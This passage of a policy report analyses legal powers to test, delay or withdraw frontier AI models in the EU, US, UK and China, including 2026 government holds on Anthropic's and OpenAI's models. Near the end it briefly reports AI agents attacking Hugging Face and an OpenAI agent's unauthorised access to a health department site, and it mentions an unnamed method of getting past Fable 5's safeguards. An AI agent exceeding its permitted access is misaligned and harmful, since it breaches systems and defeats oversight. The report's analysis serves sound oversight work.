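Comparable cases have taken much longer. In June 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted messages during a competition inspection. The fine came 15 months after the inspection, even though the facts were simple and the company cooperated. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came almost two years after the Commission opened the case. A slow case can still end in a fine, because the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

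A market restriction could come sooner, because the Commission doesn't have to fine the developer first. The European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) gives developers the rights in an earlier product-safety regulation, which normally include at least ten working days to comment on a proposed measure. If the Commission sent its proposal in week 7, it could request withdrawal in week 9 or 10. In an emergency it could act first and hear the developer afterwards.

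If the developer ignored the request, the Commission would have to start fining proceedings over that as well. The procedural rules mention periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies, but Article 101 as adopted in 2024 provides only for fines.

An interim measure may be the fastest route, but experience in competition law suggests it could still take months, which would be too slow to stop a launch planned for the next morning. In 2019 the Commission took nearly four months to order the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms while an investigation continued. It hadn't used the power for 18 years.

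### Going to the EU courts

The developer has two months and ten days to challenge a decision in the EU's General Court. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also annul an unlawful access decision or market restriction, but a challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the developer must normally comply in the meantime.

To get a suspension, the developer must show that it has an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that the balance of interests favours it. The restriction stands unless the developer meets this test, whereas in a contract dispute the safety institute has to persuade a judge to act. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable harm unless it threatens a company's survival.

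TikTok's owner, ByteDance, failed this test in a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In November 2023 it asked the court to suspend a decision that brought it under those rules, partly because it feared having to disclose secrets about how it profiled users. The court's president refused about twelve weeks later, finding that ByteDance had not shown a real risk of this. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would have a better argument, since nobody can undo a leak, but it would need evidence that the AI Office's security was inadequate.

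Amazon did better at first. In September 2023 the court's president suspended its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of its advertisements. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. The Commission would use the same reasoning to defend a hold on a frontier model. However, a judge can suspend a decision briefly while considering the application, and a few weeks could be enough for a developer to launch.

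### August to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple request" without being fined, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception.

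*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and cites a report that most were companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

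By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The formal requests are a step towards an evaluation, because the AI Office can test a model for compliance only if its Article 91 requests have not produced enough information.

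In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions and describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No Article 92 access decision, Article 93 measure or fine was publicly known.

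The EU gained access to one of Anthropic's most capable models through negotiation. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 after "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Approved partners had been using the model since June. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier and that ENISA still had no access to version 5.1. OpenAI had already given the agency access to GPT-6 Astra.

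A formal request for Mythos 5 might have raised a question about the Act's scope. If Anthropic had supplied the model only to partners outside the EU, it could have argued that the model was not on the EU market. A developer that releases a model in stages, starting with American customers, may therefore leave the AI Office's authority over it unclear during the months when an examination would be most useful.

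### Can recall replace a duty to wait?

Toys and phones can generally be sold in Europe once the manufacturer declares them safe. Authorities later check some of them and recall the dangerous ones. The case for treating AI models the same way is that harmless models, presumably the great majority, reach people without delay, a small office can concentrate on the few that cause concern, and wide use reveals faults that a month of testing would miss. A hosted model is also much easier to recall than a toy, as Anthropic's rapid suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed.

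That argument fails for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. For hosted models, the main difficulty is the time before the recall. Even on the favourable timetable above, the Commission would request withdrawal two or three weeks after release, while the attack on Hugging Face in July took five days. An emergency measure would be quicker, but only if officials already knew about the danger, which is unlikely if they have had no chance to test the model.

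If an official is busy or undecided, a duty to wait keeps the model unreleased until the waiting period ends, whereas a recall system leaves it on the market. Officials, like judges, may also hesitate to withdraw a service that customers already rely on.

Neither a mandatory EU waiting period nor an EU recall would stop a criminal elsewhere from using a model to attack a European hospital. A waiting period would also mean that European companies got new defensive tools later than their competitors. Recall is therefore a reasonable substitute for a waiting period when a model is hosted and its likely harms build up slowly, but a poor one when a model could do serious damage in the first week after release.

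The EU could reduce the gap by requiring the Code's model report 20 business days before release, without imposing a general duty to wait. The AI Office would then have test results while it could still request access, and evidence to support an interim measure if the developer refused.

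## Laws and bills in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Several bills in the US Congress would impose the compulsory wait that EU law lacks, but none had become law by December 2026. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that make companies publish and report information but don't give officials a right to test models. The British government is seeking inspection powers. China already makes companies obtain clearance before they open a generative AI service to the public.

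### Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has twice proposed a compulsory wait. On 29 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to continue.

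The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require frontier developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board could therefore examine a model, and the developer would have to wait before releasing it. If the board received a model on 1 March, the developer could not lawfully release it before 15 April, so the day-4 launch in the hypothetical case would clearly break the law.

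The board would also set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and might keep models that failed them off the market. Cruz objected that this gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". A court would then presumably decide whether to hold back a model, as courts decide whether to block a merger when American officials object to it.

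The bill Warner introduced on 21 July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is the best guide to how he might enforce a wait. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors for the bill. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The access would include the weights and the software needed to run the model, so the NSA could test a copy on its own computers without relying on the developer's interface.

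Enforcement would work as follows:

1. If the director of NIST, the federal standards agency, finds that a developer released a model without giving the required access, he notifies the attorney general.
2. The attorney general notifies the developer, which has seven calendar days to put things right. It must withdraw the model and give the NSA access.
3. If the developer does not, it faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available. The bill sets no maximum.

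Suppose the developer gives access on 1 March and launches on 5 March, 17 days early. NIST takes a week to establish the violation, and the attorney general sends the notice on 12 March. The developer withdraws the model on 19 March, the last day allowed, and can presumably release it again on 22 March, when the 21 days have passed. The developer owes nothing, even though it sold the model for two weeks during the waiting period.

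Another problem is that the fine counts the days on which the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA would issue after testing. If the NSA sent its guidance on 4 March, a launch the next day would break the 21-day rule but might incur no fine. If the NSA never sent any, the fine would have no clear end. The fine also applies only while the developer "controlled" the model. A company that had published its weights could argue that it no longer controlled the copies, but it couldn't use the seven-day escape, because it couldn't withdraw them.

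King & Spalding points out that the July bill would not require developers to get government approval before release or to fix problems the examiners find, so it gives the government no power to block a release.

The bill instructs the attorney general to enforce these rules but doesn't mention injunctions. A court might grant one anyway. In *United States v. Republic Steel* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed an injunction against steel companies whose waste had made a river near Chicago too shallow for ships, although the statute didn't expressly provide one for that kind of violation. Under later cases, the government would still have to persuade a judge that an order was justified, so a clause expressly authorizing injunctions would be safer.

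### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Developers would have to take part and supply what the department requested, such as code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938*), ten times Warner's minimum.

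The bill's ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has met its obligation to take part in testing, and a developer can take part and still do badly. On that reading, the bill gives the department a strong access right but no power to reject a dangerous model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) instead describes the bill as prohibiting deployment until a model meets the required safety criteria, which would let the department refuse a model that fails them.

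The bill also lacks a fixed waiting period. A developer that handed over everything on day 1 and launched on day 4 could argue that it had complied. The department could answer that taking part means staying until the tests end, or it could keep asking for more material, and either response could make the wait indefinite.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment, on national security grounds.

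### Bills that would let officials refuse

By autumn 2026, some negotiators wanted more than a waiting period. A Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

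Three newer proposals would also give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies do for new drugs.

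Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would still change developers' legal position a great deal, because they can decline to take part in the August framework, but launching without approval would be unlawful under the Act. With a published law, developers would also know what standard they had to meet and have something definite to challenge in court.

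The FRONTIER Act's July text relied more on private examiners. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to hire one for continuing assessments. Civil penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the federal attorney general, so a case could still be brought if the federal administration didn't want to sue.

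None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, another federal draft, would restrict state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. While such a clause was in force, a developer could probably ignore a new state law requiring a 30-day wait.

### Anthropic's proposal

In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should ultimately have a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered lawmakers a set of options instead of a single design.

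Developers would test their own models and regularly hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would then review the published documents. It could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger.

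In the hypothetical case, an evaluator that got three days instead of 30 could report that it had too little time. The proposal's most useful idea for access rights is that the agency would then have grounds to act without proving that the model was dangerous.

But the remedy would probably arrive too late for that launch. The framework does not require the developer to wait, and the ban applies to "further" models until the developer corrects the violation. The model already released would normally stay available, because Anthropic would allow restrictions on deployed models only in extreme cases. The threat could still deter a company that releases a new model every few weeks, since a ban on the next one might cost it more than a fine.

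One option would require the agency to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it directly. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would partly meet the free-speech and due-process objections to an official veto, and it resembles what Cruz seemed to want from independent judges.

Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in how strict they are and whom they cover. The duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds exempt small companies, but a well-equipped laboratory below them could publish the weights of a dangerous model without any of the proposed checks.

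### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. The amendments also removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosure rules, so developers send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead.

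New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The legislature's original 2025 version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither law gives officials a right to test a model, before or after release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four elements common to state and international rules on frontier AI: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A developer can satisfy all four with its own tests and documents.

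A disclosure law might briefly delay a launch. California's unfair-competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, which could include asking a court to block a model's release until its developer published a required report. The developer could then publish the report and launch the model the same day.

California came closer to enforcement by injunction with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill required safety protocols, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* summarises. Its final text also forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. But no public examiner would have tested the model beforehand, so the attorney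 general would have depended largely on the company's own documents for evidence to support an injunction.

### Britain's missing power

The UK's Labour government took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the planned bill would have required these companies to hand over large models to UK AISI for testing, and that ministers had delayed it partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The government later abandoned the plan for mandatory testing before release.

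In October 2026 the government revived part of the idea by proposing a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would add powers to inspect and test AI models, backed by sanctions. The clause had not become law by December. The bill mainly updates 2018 rules on the cybersecurity of essential services such as energy and transport. As introduced in November 2025, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for serious breaches of those rules. It also let ministers issue national-security directions to the organisations it regulates.

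An inspection power alone would not require a developer to delay a model's release. Parliament would also have to ban release during the inspection, or let ministers direct a developer to withhold a particular model, and such directions would have to be able to cover models not yet on sale.

Even if the final law relied on fines, an English court might stop a developer that planned to pay them and launch anyway. In *Stoke-on-Trent v B&Q* (1984), the House of Lords upheld an injunction against a chain of DIY shops that kept opening illegally on Sundays because the extra profit exceeded the fines. The attorney general, or a regulator with a statutory power to sue, could use the same argument against a frontier developer. Either would have to show that fines would not secure compliance, which is easier once the developer has announced an unlawful launch.

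Two parliamentary committees looked at the gap in autumn 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, and it considered prior approval for high-risk activities. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI systems, so a law based on its report might not focus on frontier models.

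*Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (HC 689), a House of Commons committee report published in November, deals more directly with frontier models. It covers access to models, evidence of safety before release and the power to stop a model. The government normally replies to Commons committees within two months, so its reply would be due in January 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Any access right in the near future is therefore more likely to come from the cybersecurity bill.

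### China's filing system

China has had a power to refuse release since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. The measures apply to companies that offer text, images or other AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most general chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

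The process usually works like this:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable in a random sample of 1,000 or more.
2. It separately checks that the model refuses questions it should refuse and doesn't refuse harmless ones.
3. It sends the results, along with information about its training data and safeguards, to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there test the model themselves.
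4. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can open the service to the public.

In practice, officials treat the "filing" as permission to launch, although the word suggests that a company merely notifies the regulator. The measures do not explicitly forbid a launch before officials approve. Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited access until 31 August, when the regulator cleared it and several competitors. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services, so the system has not prevented a large industry from developing.

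The measures also give officials the right to examine services already in operation. During an inspection, a company must explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical support. Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules and order corrections, and they can suspend its service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing, which did not need a court's permission, warned a company that had offered ChatGPT to the public without completing the assessment, and ordered it to stop.

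China's experience also supports requiring regulators to meet deadlines and give reasons. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company failed its first review without a clear explanation, adjusted its model by guesswork and passed after several months. A regulator that doesn't have to give reasons can demand almost any change, because the company can't tell which demands the law supports.

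Much of the test concerns political content. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of people's rights. It was not designed to measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The filing system therefore shows that a state can hold back public AI services, but it is weak evidence that examiners can catch the dangers that most concern CAISI and UK AISI.

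The Chinese measures also exempt research and internal use that don't involve a service to the public in China. A laboratory that only publishes its weights for download is arguably not providing a service either, and foreign users can run the model without any Chinese filing. Like the August framework in the United States, the system therefore gives regulators the most control over services that a company could withdraw anyway.

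The main legal change in 2026 was an increase in fines for several kinds of violation under China's Cybersecurity Law. The amendments that raised them took effect on 1 January and also added a provision on AI safety supervision. The filing requirement remained in place.

### The instruments compared

This table covers the main laws and proposals. Where a bill has changed or has no settled text, it describes the version discussed above.

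| Instrument | Access right | Duty to wait | Power to refuse | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | For a Commerce Department board | At least 45 days after access | Possibly, through binding standards | Board enforces its standards | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
| Warner's July bill | For the NSA, including weights | At least 21 days after access | No | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to cure | Introduced |
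| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | For the Energy Department | Until the developer complies, with no fixed period | Not clearly | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
| MONITOR Act | For a Commerce Department regulator | Until approval | Yes | Regulator can block release | Newly proposed |
| Anthropic's proposal | For an independent evaluator | No | Only for listed violations | Fines, bans on further models, limits on use | Policy proposal |
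| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | No testing by officials | No fixed period | Court could forbid an unreasonably risky release | Injunction, penalties and damages | Vetoed in 2024 |
| UK law | None in force | No | No | None for refusing access | Inspection and testing clause proposed |
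| China's interim measures | For the internet regulator | Until it accepts the filing | Yes | Warning, suspension or blocking | In force |

### Enforcing an order against a foreign developer

If Parliament gave UK AISI a statutory right to 30 days of testing, a British order could legally bind an American developer with no British office, staff or bank account, but enforcing the order would be harder if the developer refused to comply.

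Parliament would first have to make clear that the law applies abroad. In *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), British investigators demanded documents from an American engineering company that had never done business in the UK. The UK Supreme Court held that the statute they had used didn't extend to such a company, because courts presume that Parliament doesn't legislate for foreigners' conduct abroad unless it makes that intention plain. An AI law could overcome the presumption by expressly covering any developer that offers a model to people in Britain.

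The Online Safety Act 2023 takes that approach to websites. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request for information. The site refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. If a company has no assets in Britain, the regulator would need help from American courts, which traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines.

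A contract could make recovery easier. If the developer had agreed to pay UK AISI $1 million for each lost day of testing, the institute could win a judgment in England and ask an American state court to enforce it as an ordinary debt, though the developer might object that the sum was a penalty. American courts are much less willing to enforce a foreign injunction, so if the institute wanted to stop the launch, the contract should let it seek an injunction directly from a court where the developer is based.

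An English court can also issue an injunction against a company abroad if it has jurisdiction over the dispute. If the company disobeyed, the court could seize any property it later brought to Britain. Directors who knowingly helped break the order might face punishment if they visited. These threats would matter more to a company that hoped to expand in the UK.

Court orders are often easier to enforce against businesses inside Britain than against a developer abroad. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. An AI law could extend such orders to app stores and cloud companies. British customers may also owe the developer money. If a bank owed it £2 million in subscription fees, a court could order the bank to pay that sum towards an unpaid judgment against the developer.

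Blocking would keep most British users from a hosted model while the institute finished its tests, although some would get round it with a VPN. It would not stop the developer from launching in other countries, and it would do little to restrict access to an open-weight model.

China uses the same method more forcefully. Its interim measures let the internet regulator call for technical action against a foreign service that breaks the rules, and the country already has an extensive system for blocking foreign websites. Britain has no such system, and the public probably wouldn't support building one to enforce a 30-day wait.

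The United States would face a similar problem with a Chinese laboratory that published its weights. A fine of $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets. But many laboratories distribute their models through Hugging Face, an American company, and a US court could order Hugging Face to remove the files or, if the government acted in time, not to host them.

The problem is smaller for most leading developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Google DeepMind is headquartered there. Parliament could cover the others by requiring any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to appoint a local representative, as the EU AI Act requires of developers outside the EU. It could also require a deposit, which the government would keep if the company released a model before the wait ended.

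## Releases delayed or withdrawn in 2026 without an enforceable access right

US officials have held up frontier models without waiting for Congress to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of a third. By July, officials were reportedly also choosing which organisations could use restricted models. Florida's attorney general has taken a slower route, asking a state court to stop OpenAI developing new models. None of these officials relied on an access right. The federal interventions took effect within hours or days, but the government published neither its reasons nor end dates for the holds.

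### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The government had already tested the model, so a guaranteed right to do so would have added little.

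The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models available.

The directive concerned nationality because US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or going to court. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in April 2025 over chips designed for China.

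The directive restricted access by nationality, but the apparent concern was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the directive and kept selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. If developers adopt them, a similar directive might cut off far fewer users.

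Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds in the same statement. It said the letter contained no details of the national-security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In its view, the reported weakness was narrow and gave users only what they could get from other public models. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt all new frontier releases. Outsiders can't easily check this account because the government has not published the directive and may have had classified evidence that it didn't share.

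The government lifted the hold in stages. Perez cites press reports that it had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and that Anthropic had made a commitment about protocols for future releases. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated method. It restored access from 30 June and made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

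OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

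OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it opened a preview of the model's three versions to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear each customer first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that officials decided case by case and that their criteria were unclear.

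Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to launch a couple of weeks later. CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The White House cleared the launch after the tests and talks with executives (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

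Officials cited security concerns but did not cite any law that obliged OpenAI to wait. Perez attributes their leverage to OpenAI's voluntary agreement with CAISI, although nothing published about that agreement indicates that it requires a developer to delay a launch.

The most likely reason for OpenAI's consent is fear of regulation. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and could have sent OpenAI a similar directive. OpenAI also sells to federal agencies and had future contracts to protect. But neither motive was necessarily decisive. Axios's source said that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos.

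### Who may use a restricted model

Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give selected organisations early or less restricted models so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. OpenAI's is called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding who could take part, as the companies had previously done. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

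Government records support part of this report. The messages clearing partners, which the government withheld from Protect Democracy, begin on 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. It remains unclear whether a lab could have ignored a refusal.

The source of the government's leverage is harder to identify in this case. A company that wants government contracts, or quick clearance for its next model, has reason not to argue over one customer. It may also fear another export directive. No participant has publicly said which of these mattered.

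Much of the harm falls on organisations that officials leave off the list. A water company that wanted to use the model to check its control software might never learn that the government had objected, and it would have no written decision to challenge. By contrast, when the Commerce Department intends to refuse an ordinary export licence, it must normally give the applicant its reasons and 20 days to respond. The government has not announced when its vetting of partners will end.

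### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June. The state alleged deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, among other claims, and sought damages, disgorgement, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

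The parties then spent much of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that the claims depended on a federal law about children's data, and the state asked the judge on 10 July to send it back (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). The judge decided that the federal court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September.

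On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (motion quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked for orders keeping minors off ChatGPT and stopping OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety. The proposed ban on development would go further than a duty to wait before release, because it would cover training and internal testing.

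Florida's evidence included the break-in at Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The state also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

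If a judge found that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the deception claim could justify ordering the company to correct its statements, but it would be a weak reason to stop it from training a new model. Florida relies mainly on public nuisance for that part of its request. Public nuisance traditionally means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

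Courts have often resisted using nuisance law to regulate an industry. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County wanted a judge to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. A Florida appeals court rejected the claim as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. That defense would be harder for OpenAI to use against Florida, since it runs its own hosted models and was itself testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Miami-Dade ruling is a bigger obstacle for Florida, because the state is asking a county judge to set safety conditions for a national industry's research.

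The proposed order is also vague. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, but the phrase "third-party approved" doesn't identify who would approve the safeguards or by what standard. An order that named an examiner, a set of tests and a deadline would be easier to obey and enforce.

Uthmeier used the industry's own warnings against OpenAI. Stan quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it wanted policies for the whole industry, which is different from accepting an order that leaves competitors free to continue. Shortly before the motion, it had also announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That makes an order look less urgent, though a company can't normally end a lawsuit just by stopping the disputed conduct. In *United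 States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may still grant an injunction if there is a real danger that the conduct will resume.

No ruling on Florida's motion was publicly known by early December. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, so nine state courts may consider similar claims in parallel. The courts could reach different conclusions about OpenAI's conduct. Iowa's suit also includes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

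### The levers compared with an access right

The last row of this table describes an access right combined with a statutory duty to wait 30 days.

| Case | Lever | Speed | Published reasons | Review by a court | End of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
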